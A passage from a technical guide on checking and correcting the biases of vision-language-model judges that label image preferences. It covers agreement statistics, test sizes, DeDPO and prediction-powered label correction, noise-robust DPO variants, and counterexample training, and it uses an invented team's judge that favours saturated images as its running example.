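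Judges have improved since then. Kumar and colleagues report results on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has 1,000 pairs with known preferences for each of four tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for two tasks and the average for all four. MJ1 is a small VLM that Kumar and colleagues trained as a judge.

| Judge | Images from text | Visual reasoning | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
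| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 76.4 | 77.0 |

MJ1's overall lead over Gemini 3 Pro is within sampling error, though its lead on generated images is larger. The lowest scores matter more for the invented team. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored close to chance on this benchmark but matched just over 80% of human choices in the tests by Pham and colleagues. The two tests used different pairs and prompts, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they do show that a judge's agreement rate on one dataset is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

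Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026), in *Modality Maturity Index*, instead asked whether a single output is correct. Gemini 3 Flash applied written criteria to text, images, audio and video, while people judged the same outputs without seeing the criteria. The judge and the people agreed on 70.8% of 1,499 judgements and on 66.5% of those about images. In a small sample of outputs that the judge had passed and people had failed, most were edits of a picture or video that had not stayed faithful to the original. The judge had also received the original, so missing information did not cause the error.

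The most encouraging result is also the most recent, from November 2026. *PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a judge of pixel art. Twelve AI systems each completed 100 drawing and editing tasks, and ten people with professional art backgrounds ranked the twelve results for every task. The judge scored each picture separately, so position could not bias its scores.

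The team compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The judge's average τ with the raters' combined ranking was 0.557. Ignoring ties, the judge put about 78% of pairs in the same order as the combined ranking did. The team then compared each rater with the average of the other nine. The raters scored between 0.465 and 0.649. The judge scored 0.554, higher than three of the ten raters.

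On this task, the judge was about as close to the group's view as an individual artist was. It could still be biased, because its errors could all be in the same direction while the artists' errors differ. The result also may not hold for photographs or other judges. Under the same procedure, τ was 0.058 lower for Claude Opus 5 and 0.144 lower for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

### Why an agreement rate can mislead

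Part of any agreement is chance. If a judge and a person each approve 90% of outputs at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Scott's π corrects for this:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. For a yes-or-no decision, P_e = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of "yes" verdicts from both sides combined. The scale is the same as for Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

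In the study by Patel and colleagues, "correct" and "incorrect" were both common, so chance agreement was close to 50% and an observed agreement of 70.8% gives a π of 0.41. Video had the highest agreement, at 74.4%, but a π of only 0.31. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 63%, which occurs when roughly three-quarters of the verdicts are the same. Audio had slightly lower agreement than video, at 73.6%, but a higher π of 0.45. For images, π was 0.28.

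An agreement rate also needs a human rate for comparison, and the way the human rate is calculated can inflate it. Zhu and colleagues report that a single designer reaches 74.1% on their data. They calculate this as the share of the five designers' votes that went to the winning image, so each designer is compared with a majority that includes their own vote. Five designers choosing at random would score about 69% by this method.

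The published vote counts allow a stricter calculation. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%. Comparing each designer only with the other four, and counting a tie as half, gives:

1 × 0.173 + 0.8 × 0.361 + 0.3 × 0.466 ≈ 0.60

The last weight is low because leaving out one of the three people in the majority creates a tie, while leaving out either of the other two leaves a three-to-one majority against that person. The best VLM judge's 54% is still below 60%, but the gap is much smaller than in the published comparison. Much of the disagreement comes from the designers' different tastes.

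Rankings of whole systems can look accurate even when individual labels are not. In PixelBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agreed with people much less than GPT-6 Astra did on individual tasks, yet both judges' rankings of the twelve systems had the same correlation with the human ranking, 0.958. Averaging over 100 tasks removes many errors from a leaderboard, but preference training uses the individual labels, so those errors remain in the data.

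Finally, a judge's bias may not show up in its agreement rate at all. In the invented team's evenly matched pairs, a judge that always picked the more saturated image would still match a user's choice half the time, just as an unbiased judge would. To detect the bias, the team has to compare how often the judge picks the more saturated image with how often users do.

### A validation procedure

The team can combine these checks before it labels the full dataset:

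1. Draw a human reference sample at random from the pairs the judge will label, with the same mix of prompts and generators. Use one part to choose the judge and its prompt, and keep the rest for the final test.
2. Ask several people from the target audience to label each pair independently. Measure how often they disagree, and compare each person only with the others.
3. Run the judge in both orders with the exact prompt, image size and settings planned for the full dataset.
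4. For each feature of interest, select the pairs in which only one image has it. Subtract the share of human choices that went to that image from the judge's share.
5. Repeat the comparison for subgroups, such as portraits, landscapes and images containing text.
6. Run counterfactual pairs for each feature, and have people label some of them.
7. Apply an acceptance rule that the team wrote down before seeing any results.

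Using separate data for tuning and testing prevents a team from choosing a prompt that happens to suit its test pairs. In PixelBench, Hong and colleagues chose their prompts using earlier artworks and then kept the prompts fixed. Testing subgroups separately also matters, because the judge's average τ in PixelBench was 0.697 on canvases larger than 64 pixels but 0.472 on those of 16 pixels or smaller.

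The comparison in step 4 uses real pairs, in which the more saturated image may also be sharper or better composed. The counterfactual pairs in step 6 differ only in saturation, but may look less natural. If the judge favours saturated images in both steps, that is strong evidence of a problem. If it favours them only in the real pairs, it may be responding to something that accompanies saturation.

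### How many pairs the test needs

If an indifferent judge labels n independent counterfactual pairs, the standard error of its observed share is √(0.25/n). With 100 pairs, this is 5 percentage points, so a result of 60% is 2 standard errors from 50%. With 400 pairs, it is 2.5 points, so the same result is 4 standard errors away.

Two standard errors is a common threshold for suspecting a real effect, but a test will miss an effect of exactly that size about half the time. For a sample of 100 and an expected rate of 50%, the threshold is 60%. If the judge's true rate is also 60%, about half of all such samples will fall below the threshold. The table gives the approximate chance that a sample passes it.

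| True lean | Pairs | Distance from 50%, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 2 | 50% |
| 60% | 400 | 4 | 98% |
| 55% | 100 | 1 | 16% |
| 55% | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| 55% | 1,600 | 4 | 98% |

Detecting a lean half as large takes four times as many pairs. The original judge in the running example, with its 55% lean, would therefore probably pass a test with only 100 pairs.

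The calculation assumes that people are known to be indifferent. If the team must also estimate people's preference, using 400 choices from the judge and 400 from people on separate pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points. A gap between 60% and 50% is then 2.8 standard errors instead of 4. Pairs from the same prompt also tend to resemble each other, so 400 pairs from 400 prompts give more information than 400 pairs from 20 prompts. Asking the judge about the same pair again does not add an independent pair.

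Testing subgroups or extra features also requires more data. Splitting 400 pairs evenly between four subgroups leaves 100 in each, too few to detect a 55% lean reliably. Testing 20 harmless features at the 2-standard-error threshold will produce about one false alarm on average, so the team should confirm any suspicious result on new pairs.

### Setting the acceptance rule

A better acceptance rule than "no significant bias" sets the largest bias the team will tolerate and requires the whole 95% confidence interval to fall within that limit. A biased judge will almost always pass the "no significant bias" rule if the test is small enough. With 400 pairs, the interval extends about 5 percentage points either way, so even a measured rate of exactly 50% would only just rule out a true rate of 55%.

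The limit should depend on how strongly the team plans to optimise. Suppose 30% of the generator's images are saturated and the team will accept at most 35% after training. Under the ideal formula for penalised training, the judge can pick the saturated image up to 55.7% of the time at β = 1, but only 50.6% at β = 0.1, where the penalty is weaker. If the judge picks the saturated image in exactly 50% of test pairs, showing that it is within the first limit takes about 310 pairs, and showing that it is within the second takes about 31,000.

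These numbers apply only roughly to real training, but they show that a judge can be good enough for light training and unsuitable for heavy training. A team may be able to afford tens of thousands of judge calls on edited images, but usually not the same number of human labels. For heavy training, testing the judge will rarely be enough, and the team will also need to correct the labels statistically or retrain the judge.

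### Comparing the remedies

Order swapping, abstention and judge panels all combine or discard answers. The table shows the results for evenly matched pairs, assuming each answer independently has a 55% chance of favouring the more saturated image.

| Method | Labels favouring the saturated image | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per pair | 55% | All |
| Both orders, keeping only matching choices | 60% | About half |
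| Majority of three judges with the same lean | 57% | All |
| Majority of nine judges with the same lean | 62% | All |
| Majority of three judges that pick it 55%, 50% and 45% of the time | 50% | All |

Order swapping removes choices that depend on position, so it is worth doing for any judge that compares images. But it doesn't remove a preference for saturation, because the judge tends to favour the saturated image in either position. In 2,000 evenly matched pairs, the saturated image would win in both orders 605 times and the other image 405 times. The team would discard the remaining 990 pairs. Saturated images would still lead by 200 wins, the same margin as with one answer per pair.

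The judge can also abstain from pairs it finds too close to call. This can raise accuracy on the remaining labels, but the team must also report how many pairs were dropped. In MJ-Bench, GPT-4o was right on 100% of the safety pairs it decided. Its score fell to 35.3% when ties counted as errors, because it had decided only about a third of the pairs.

The pairs that remain may also be unrepresentative. Asaria and colleagues found a much higher flip rate when both images came from the same generator. If that is typical, a swap filter will keep a larger share of the pairs that mix generators, and the dataset will then give more weight to differences in style between generators. Comparing discard rates across features and generators would reveal this.

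Judge panels help when the members make different mistakes. A standard estimate of how many independent judges a panel is worth is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping. Its 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any of its members. Correlations were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a different family helped more than adding another prompt within the same family.

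As the panel grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.36 even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.8 independent votes. Two studies of language-model judges found similar limits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were worth 3.51 votes, even when they agreed unanimously. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

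Averaging the votes of a panel cannot remove a bias that all its judges share, just as averaging repeated votes from one judge cannot remove that judge's bias. In the FRAME results, most judges gave brighter images higher scores, so combining their votes would reinforce that error. Some judges scored smoothed faces higher and others scored them lower, so those biases could partly cancel. A team should therefore choose panel members by their measured biases as well as their overall accuracy, and then test the panel as if it were a single judge.

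A reference image shows the judge what a good result might look like. Asaria and colleagues found that, without one, a judge can reward a clean 3D object that does not match the photograph. In PixelBench, adding a reference raised the judge's τ from 0.544 to 0.557. The gain is small, and eight of the ten human raters had seen the same references, which may have brought their rankings closer to the judge's.

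Most of the PixelBench references came from another image generator, GPT-Image-2. The researchers told the judge not to reward resemblance to the reference, but FRAME shows that such instructions do not always work. A reference with strong colours could therefore introduce the bias the team is trying to remove. The team should repeat its saturation test with the reference in place, and then again with a less saturated copy.

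## Correcting the judge's labels with a small human sample

A judge that fails its test can still be useful, because a team can use a small set of human labels to find its errors and help offset them. How much the human labels help depends on how the team combines them with the judge's.

### Why mixing does little

The invented team selects 1,000 of its evenly matched pairs, each with one saturated image. People label 250 of them and choose the saturated image half the time. The judge with the stronger bias towards saturation labels the other 750 and chooses the saturated image 60% of the time. If the team pools the labels without correcting them, the saturated image wins 125 + 450 = 575 pairs, or 57.5%.

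Under the ideal formula at β = 0.1, training on this mixture gives 90% saturated images, compared with 96% for the judge's labels alone. Replacing a quarter of the judge's labels with human ones removed only a quarter of the lean, and strong optimisation magnified the rest. To keep the saturated share at 35% or below, people would need to supply about 94% of the labels.

### Subtracting the judge's error

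DeDPO, Pham and colleagues' method for diffusion models, uses the human labels to measure the judge's error. The judge labels every pair, including those labelled by people. Comparing the two sets of labels on those pairs shows how the judge's choices distort the loss, and training subtracts that distortion.

Let h be the human label and j the judge's label, each equal to 1 if the saturated image wins and 0 if the other image wins. Let p be the probability of a win for the saturated image that the model in training implies. The DPO loss for one pair is then:

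ℓ(p, h) = −h log p − (1 − h) log(1 − p)

The DeDPO loss combines two averages:

L = average over all pairs of ℓ(p, j) + average over human-labelled pairs of [ℓ(p, h) − ℓ(p, j)]

If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the whole set, the two terms that contain j have the same expected value, so they cancel on average. This leaves the loss that human labels would have given, however poor the judge is.

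The loss is also equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. Because ℓ is linear in the label, the terms for each pair merge into one, with this target:

- For a pair without a human label, the target is j.
- For a pair with a human label, the target is j + (N/n) × (h − j), where N is the total number of pairs and n the number with human labels.

In the example, N/n is 4. The judge's average label is 0.6 and the average human label is 0.5, so the average target on the human-labelled pairs is 0.6 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.2. On the other 750 pairs, the average target stays at 0.6. The overall average is (250 × 0.2 + 750 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.5, which matches the average human label.

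The judge must not be trained on the human labels used for the correction. If the team fine-tunes the judge on those 250 pairs, it may reproduce their labels almost perfectly. The difference h − j then shrinks towards zero on those pairs, and the correction vanishes while the judge's errors on other pairs remain. Splitting the human labels between training the judge and computing the correction avoids this, but Pham and colleagues warn that it noticeably weakens both when labels are scarce. They recommend a judge that has already been trained on other data.

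### The cost in variance

The targets average 0.2, but some are extreme. On evenly matched pairs, a person's choice is unrelated to the judge's, so the 250 human-labelled pairs would typically split as follows.

| Judge picks | Person picks | Pairs | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated image | Saturated image | 75 | 1 |
| Saturated image | Other image | 75 | −3 |
| Other image | Saturated image | 50 | 4 |
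| Other image | Other image | 50 | 0 |

A target of −3 is outside the range of a probability, and the loss for a pair with that target has no minimum. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's log-odds is p minus the target. When p is 0.5, an ordinary label of 0 gives a gradient of 0.5, while a target of −3 gives 3.5, seven times as much. As p approaches 0, the gradient for the ordinary label shrinks towards 0, but the gradient for the −3 target never falls below 3. A model that can memorise individual pairs could therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely. The convergence proof in the DeDPO paper excludes this case by assuming that the model's log-odds stay within fixed limits.

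The correction is therefore right on average but can be far off in a single sample. In the example, the corrected share of wins for the saturated image has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. At β = 0.1, a share one standard error below 50% would lead to 8% saturated images after training, and a share one standard error above would lead to 69%. Using only the 250 human labels reduces the standard error to 3.2 points and narrows the range to 11–60%, so the team would do better to ignore the judge's labels on these pairs.

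*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off for prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for correcting cheap labels with a few reliable ones. It studies the simplest case, estimating an average. With plentiful judge labels, the variance of the corrected estimate depends on how much h − j varies, whereas the variance of the human-only estimate depends on how much h varies. If human and judge choices both split evenly, the correction helps only when the judge disagrees with people on fewer than 25% of pairs. At 20% disagreement, 250 human labels with the correction are as informative as about 310 without it.

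The correction can also give the judge's labels less weight. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the judge's part of the loss by a weight λ, where 1 gives the full correction and 0 ignores the judge. The loss is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the team can choose the value that minimises the variance. At 20% disagreement, the best choice makes 250 human labels about as precise as 390 would be without the judge.

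*PPI++* describes the tuned estimate as never worse than using human labels alone. Mani and colleagues show that this holds only when human labels are plentiful, because the team has to estimate λ from the same labels. For normally distributed data, the tuned estimate improves on human labels alone only if the correlation between human and judge labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 human labels and 0.06 with 250. Tuning λ and estimating the average on the same labels also makes the result look more certain than it is. Using a separate half of the labels for each task fixes this, but raises the thresholds to 0.35 and 0.09.

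A weak judge may add almost nothing. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that language-model judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' own individual ratings. The typical judge-assisted estimate was exactly as variable as one from human ratings alone, and its intervals were wider at every labelling budget. Even an ideal linear correction could have reduced the standard deviation by only 4.3%.

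Collecting more judge labels does not solve this problem. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives the best precision that any standard estimator can reach when the judge's biases are unknown. In the paper's setting of ranking models, the human comparisons determine the leading term of that limit.

### Results with a quarter of the human labels

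Pham and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on the HPDv2 dataset and on FiFA, a filtered set of human preferences. The table shows each model's average PickScore, where higher is better.

| Training labels | SD 1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 judge, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
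| 1,250 human and 3,750 judge, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On FiFA, the corrected labels gave about the same score as a full set of human labels, while plain mixing gave little or no benefit over the 1,250 human labels alone. The gaps of about 0.2 between mixing and correction are large compared with the standard deviation of about 0.01 between test runs. On HPDv2, even quadrupling the human labels hardly changed the score, so this dataset is a weak test of any method. Mixing slightly outperformed correction there with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

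The team also held the human labels at about 1,250 and increased the judge's labels to nearly 100,000. With plain mixing, PickScore peaked at 21.82 with about 9,000 judge labels and then fell to 21.69. With the correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, so the extra judge labels made little difference. Adding judge labels also makes the targets more extreme. With 80 pairs for every human label, a pair that the judge gets wrong can have a target of −79, and the whole correction depends on the one or two human labels in a random batch of 128 pairs.

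A further test used CLIP as the judge. CLIP agreed with human choices only about half the time, so its labels should add nothing to the human labels, even after correction. In three of the four combinations of generator and dataset, adding the corrected CLIP labels gave no higher score than using the human labels alone. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 on FiFA, however, they raised PickScore from 21.76 to 21.90, almost as much as Qwen's labels did. The information in CLIP's labels is unlikely to explain that gain. The amplified targets may have made training stronger. If so, the same effect could explain part of Qwen's gain in the same column.

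The experiments scored images with PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare images from 200 prompts. No people rated the images. For overall preference and visual appeal, Gemini chose the SDXL model trained with the correction over the one trained on the plain mixture 76% to 78% of the time. But in the study by Hong and colleagues, training on an HPS reward produced over-saturated images, so a higher HPSv2 score is poor evidence that a bias towards saturation has been removed.

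### Human labels from another source

DeDPO works best when people label a random sample of the same pairs as the judge. A team may instead have an older human dataset, with outputs from a different model. Xia and colleagues developed two methods for this case. The first, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), subtracts the judge's error in the same way as DeDPO but gives each human-labelled pair a weight:

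w = [π_new(A | x) / π_old(A | x)] × [π_new(B | x) / π_old(B | x)]

Here A and B are the two outputs for prompt x. π_new is the probability of each output under the model that produced the AI-labelled pairs, and π_old is the probability under the model that produced the human-labelled ones. This weight is a density ratio that makes a human-labelled pair count for more if the new model is more likely than the old one to produce it.

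Suppose 15% of the old generator's images and 30% of the new one's are saturated, and the generators are otherwise identical. A saturated image then contributes a factor of 2 and an unsaturated one a factor of 0.7/0.85, or 0.82. Multiplying the factors gives a weight of 4 for a pair of saturated images, 1.65 for a pair with one of each, and 0.68 for a pair with no saturated image.

This calculation is simple because the example has only one feature. With a real diffusion model, the team would have to estimate the ratio, and any error in the estimate would carry over into the correction. If the new generator makes images that the old one never produced, weighting cannot correct for them, because the human data contains no such images.

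The ratio also compares outputs for a given prompt and leaves the mix of prompts unchanged. In VLM training, the image is part of the prompt, so these weights cannot make answers about photographs representative of answers about generated images, or the reverse. They also cannot correct for a difference in taste between the people who labelled the old dataset and the team's users.

The second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), instead maximises the probability that people would prefer the trained model's output to the starting model's, minus the usual penalty of strength β. During training, the model produces new outputs and the judge compares them with the starting model's. DIPO uses the human sample to estimate the judge's error in these comparisons. The density ratio now depends on the model being trained, so the weights change at every step, and the algorithm caps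 extreme values.

DIPO does not need the Bradley–Terry model, so it allows for preferences that no single scale can represent, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It also has weaker conditions on the outputs, requiring only that the density ratios stay within fixed limits. The guarantee for DDPO requires the starting model to give every possible output at least some minimum probability, which is unrealistic for long texts.

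The two methods also combine errors differently. Xia and colleagues' regret bound for DIPO includes the judge's error multiplied by the error in the estimated density ratio, so that term stays small if either is accurate. But the proof also assumes that the judge's error shrinks towards zero as the data grows, which is not true of a fixed VLM with a constant bias. For DDPO, the bound on lost performance is proportional to 1/β, so strong optimisation (small β) magnifies any error that remains after correction.

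### What the text experiments measured

Xia and colleagues tested both methods on language models. In most experiments, they flipped 40% of the reference labels at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. In two other experiments, a second language model supplied the AI labels. The table gives win rates, with low-randomness generation for the summary and dialogue tasks. Win rates were measured against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

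| Task and method | Source of AI labels | Mixed labels | Corrected labels | All reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DDPO | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, DDPO | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, DDPO | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, DDPO | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Summaries, DIPO | Qwen3-30B | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

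When labels were flipped at random, DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between mixed and reference labels on summaries and dialogue. With a real model as the judge, DDPO closed 60% of the gap, while DIPO closed about 20%. DIPO+, a variant that gives human labels extra weight, reached 82.4% on that last task. When generation was more random, an uncorrected offline version of the same objective scored 74.6%, ahead of DIPO+ at 73.1% and DIPO at 67.8%.

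The last two rows are more relevant to a biased judge, but in both, the "human" labels came from a stronger language model that also scored the results. In the DDPO experiments with flipped labels, GPT-4o-mini scored the summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment classifier scored the film reviews. The experiments therefore show that a small reference sample can shift training towards the preferences of its labeller, at least as measured by a language model. The comparisons also omit a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with reference labels, so it is unclear how much the AI labels added.

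### Why noise-robust training keeps the lean

Several variants of DPO promise robustness to bad labels without any human sample. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips at random with a known probability ε below 50%. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), uses this loss:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) × L(label as given) − ε × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

If the assumption is correct, the expected loss equals the loss on clean labels. Random flips move each side's share of the labels towards 50%, and the formula reverses this shift. When one side wins a share s of the labels, rDPO trains as if the share were (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

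The formula makes a judge's bias worse because it treats the bias as a true preference that noise has weakened. With ε at 0.2, a 60% share for the saturated image becomes 0.4/0.6, or 67%. At β = 0.1, this raises the saturated share after training from 96% to 99.8%.

An older variant, conservative DPO, uses label smoothing, which adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. With the same ε, it turns 60% into 56%, and the trained share falls to 83%. This reduces the lean only by weakening every preference, so a genuine 80% preference for better composition also falls to 68%.

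*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with a bias towards long answers. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on preference data in which 30% or 50% of the pairs were chosen to favour the longer answer. The table shows the average answer length in tokens.

| Method | 30% biased pairs | 50% biased pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 407 | 418 |
| Robust DPO | 450 | 472 |
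| Conservative DPO | 366 | 361 |
| Content-aware method | 363 | 352 |

Robust DPO produced longer answers than plain DPO, as expected from the arithmetic. It also had the highest win rates with GPT-4 as the judge, at 57% and 58%, compared with 36% and 35% for plain DPO. If GPT-4 favours long answers, that could explain part of the lead.

The last row is Afzali and colleagues' own method, which needs examples of the bias. They first train the model on pairs that show the bias strongly, with a trigger phrase added to each prompt, so that the phrase switches on the biased behaviour. The main training then steers the model away from what it would do if the trigger were present. The invented team could build such examples for saturation because it already knows about that bias. The method doesn't protect against a bias nobody has identified, whereas a random human sample can correct such a bias.

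Pham and colleagues found that three noise-robust methods outperformed plain DPO when label errors were random but not when they came from an AI judge, although the error rates were similar. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on two sets of labels. Qwen's labels were wrong about 20% of the time, and the other set consisted of human labels with 20% flipped at random. With random flips, plain DPO had a PickScore of 21.49 and the three alternatives scored between 21.51 and 21.66. With Qwen's labels, plain DPO scored 21.71 and the alternatives scored between 21.52 and 21.64. DeDPO scored highest in both cases, with 21.72 on the randomly flipped labels and 21.91 on Qwen's.

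*α-DPO* changes the measure of distance that DPO implicitly minimises, so that mislabelled pairs influence a diffusion model less. This may help more with scattered mistakes than with a judge's slight bias, which is spread across many pairs, none of which looks like an obvious error.

### Cleaning existing datasets with other models

A team that trains a VLM may want to repair a public preference dataset instead of collecting new human labels. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, did this to train a reward model for VLM answers. They first built 337,000 pairs of their own, with several safeguards:

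- One model writes all the initial candidate answers to a question, so that writing style does not reveal which answer is better.
- GPT-5.2 scores the answers with a correct reference answer in view.
- It scores them first as a group and then one at a time, and a pair stays only if both rounds give the same order.

Adding the individual scores removed about 68,000 pairs from the training data but raised the reward model's accuracy across three benchmarks from 76.9% to 78.7%.

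The team also used 133,000 human comparisons of generated images. They showed the reward model both images and trained it to prefer a correct statement, such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2", over the opposite statement. In a test with 50,000 pairs, this raised accuracy to 63.1%, compared with 53.0% for an earlier method of reusing such data.

To clean five public datasets, Zhang and colleagues used the following procedure:

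1. Several existing reward models score both answers in each pair. Where their combined verdict contradicts the label, the procedure reverses the half of those labels with the strongest contradiction.
2. The team's own reward model checks every pair, and the pairs it agrees with stay.
3. Several VLMs vote on the remaining pairs, seeing the answers in both orders. The majority sets the label, and ties drop out.
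4. The team retrains its reward model on the cleaned data and repeats the process.

Adding the five datasets without cleaning lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding the cleaned versions raised it from 79.4% to 80.5%. Most of the benefit of cleaning therefore came from preventing the drop in accuracy.

This process removes errors on which models disagree, but it includes no new human sample that could reveal the errors they share. It can also overwrite good human labels, because one of the five datasets, MM-RLHF, contains human rankings that the process could reverse. On the benchmark associated with that dataset, accuracy was 92.9% with the uncleaned data and 89.4% with the cleaned data. The benchmark has only 170 test items, so chance could explain the difference, but a team should still keep the original human labels and inspect a sample of the reversals.

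### What the human sample cannot correct

The correction moves training towards the preferences of the people in the sample, including their mistakes. When Pham and colleagues examined prompts on which Qwen and people disagreed, the people often favoured photorealistic images, even when the prompt asked for a painting or the image left out requested details. Qwen followed the requested style more closely but often failed to connect terms such as "8k" with realistic texture. These are illustrative examples, so they don't show how common each error is. Where people prefer a photorealistic image to the painting requested, the correction would teach a generator to ignore the word "painting". Whether that is an improvement depends on what the team wants from its labels, so the instructions to annotators should state whether following the prompt matters more than appearance.

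A small random sample also measures rare features poorly. If only 2% of pairs contrast neon lighting with ordinary lighting, a random sample of 1,250 contains about 25 of them. The standard error of the human preference for neon is then 10 percentage points, which is too large to detect most preferences. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take 400 such pairs, which would mean having people label about 20,000 random pairs.

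For features the team already suspects, it takes fewer labels to have people label a larger share of the pairs with those features and replace the multiplier N/n with one divided by each pair's chance of selection. Suppose people label all 100 neon pairs in a set of 5,000 and spend the other 1,150 labels on the remaining 4,900 pairs. The multiplier is 1 for the neon pairs, so their targets are the human labels, and it rises only from 4 to 4.3 for the rest. The standard error for neon falls to 5 points, with almost no loss of precision elsewhere. The team needs to record each pair's chance of selection, because using the wrong multipliers biases the correction.

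No multiplier helps with a defect that both images in every pair share, such as waxy skin, because human labellers cannot penalise it either.

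## Adapting the judge and the model to the target domain

To remove waxy skin, the team has to change the images its model learns from, and it may also need to retrain a biased judge. Both are forms of domain adaptation, which means adjusting a judge, dataset or model made for one kind of data so that it works on another.

### Two mismatches

A judge mismatch arises when the judge labels material unlike its own training data. For example, the VLM judges that Zhu and colleagues tested did little better than chance on graphic design. A model mismatch arises when the trained model is used on material unlike its training data, as when a VLM trained on generated images answers questions about photographs. The same problem can occur when an image generator is trained only on generated images but its users want pictures that look like photographs.

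Suppose a team wants natural-looking portraits. Its judge learned from illustrations, where people liked strong colours, and it picks the more saturated of two equally good portraits 60% of the time. The generator gives 99% of its portraits waxy skin.

If the team retrains the judge until saturation no longer affects its choices, the share of saturated portraits stays at 30% instead of rising to 96% (under the ideal formula at β = 0.1). The skin stays waxy, because almost no pair includes a portrait without waxy skin. Density-ratio weighting doesn't help with the skin either. Moving the generator towards real photographs improves the skin, but further training on the old judge's labels still raises the share of saturated portraits to 96%.

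### Training the judge on counterexamples

If a judge likes a feature too much, a team can train it on pairs in which the worse output has that feature. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, did this for language-model judges. They had identified six biases, including a preference for long answers and for specific-sounding details. They then built 8,504 pairs in two ways:

- GPT-4 changed an instruction slightly and answered the changed version. The result was polished but off-topic. A plainer answer to the original instruction was the preferred one.
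- GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answered the original instruction with a planted error, such as a false fact or an omission. An existing reference answer was the preferred one.

The team discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right, so that only difficult ones remained. A judge trained on 268,000 existing preference examples scored 66.3% on a test of the six biases. Adding the counterexamples to its training data raised this to 85.0%. The judge also became more consistent when the answers swapped places, with agreement rising from 79.5% to 89.0%.

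The results for a reward model were more mixed. Its overall score on the bias test rose from 71.3% to 77.5%, but it did worse on three of the six biases. For the bias towards familiar facts over what the instruction asked for, its score fell from 11 out of 12 to 7 out of 12. Park and colleagues warn that a set of counterexamples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", and they recommend using it only alongside other preference data.

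The hypothetical team could build similar pairs by removing a requested object from the more saturated image. The effect on the judge depends on whether it detects the missing object. Suppose the more saturated image won 1,200 (60%) of the 2,000 evenly matched pairs in the judge's training data, and the team adds 1,000 counterexamples. If the judge overlooks the missing objects, it learns to prefer less saturated images, because the more saturated image now wins only 1,200 of 3,000 pairs (40%). If it always detects them, it can attribute the 1,000 losses to the missing objects and keep its 60% preference for the more saturated of two equally good images.

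The team can guard against the reversed bias by also removing objects from the less saturated image in some pairs. It needs evenly matched pairs with human labels to remove the preference between equally good images.

### Correcting a judge that copied its teacher

Many small judges are trained on the verdicts of a larger one and can inherit its biases. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies small judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers, some of which were in the training pairs. The researchers tested the small judges on pairs from Park and colleagues in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer and another model the better one.

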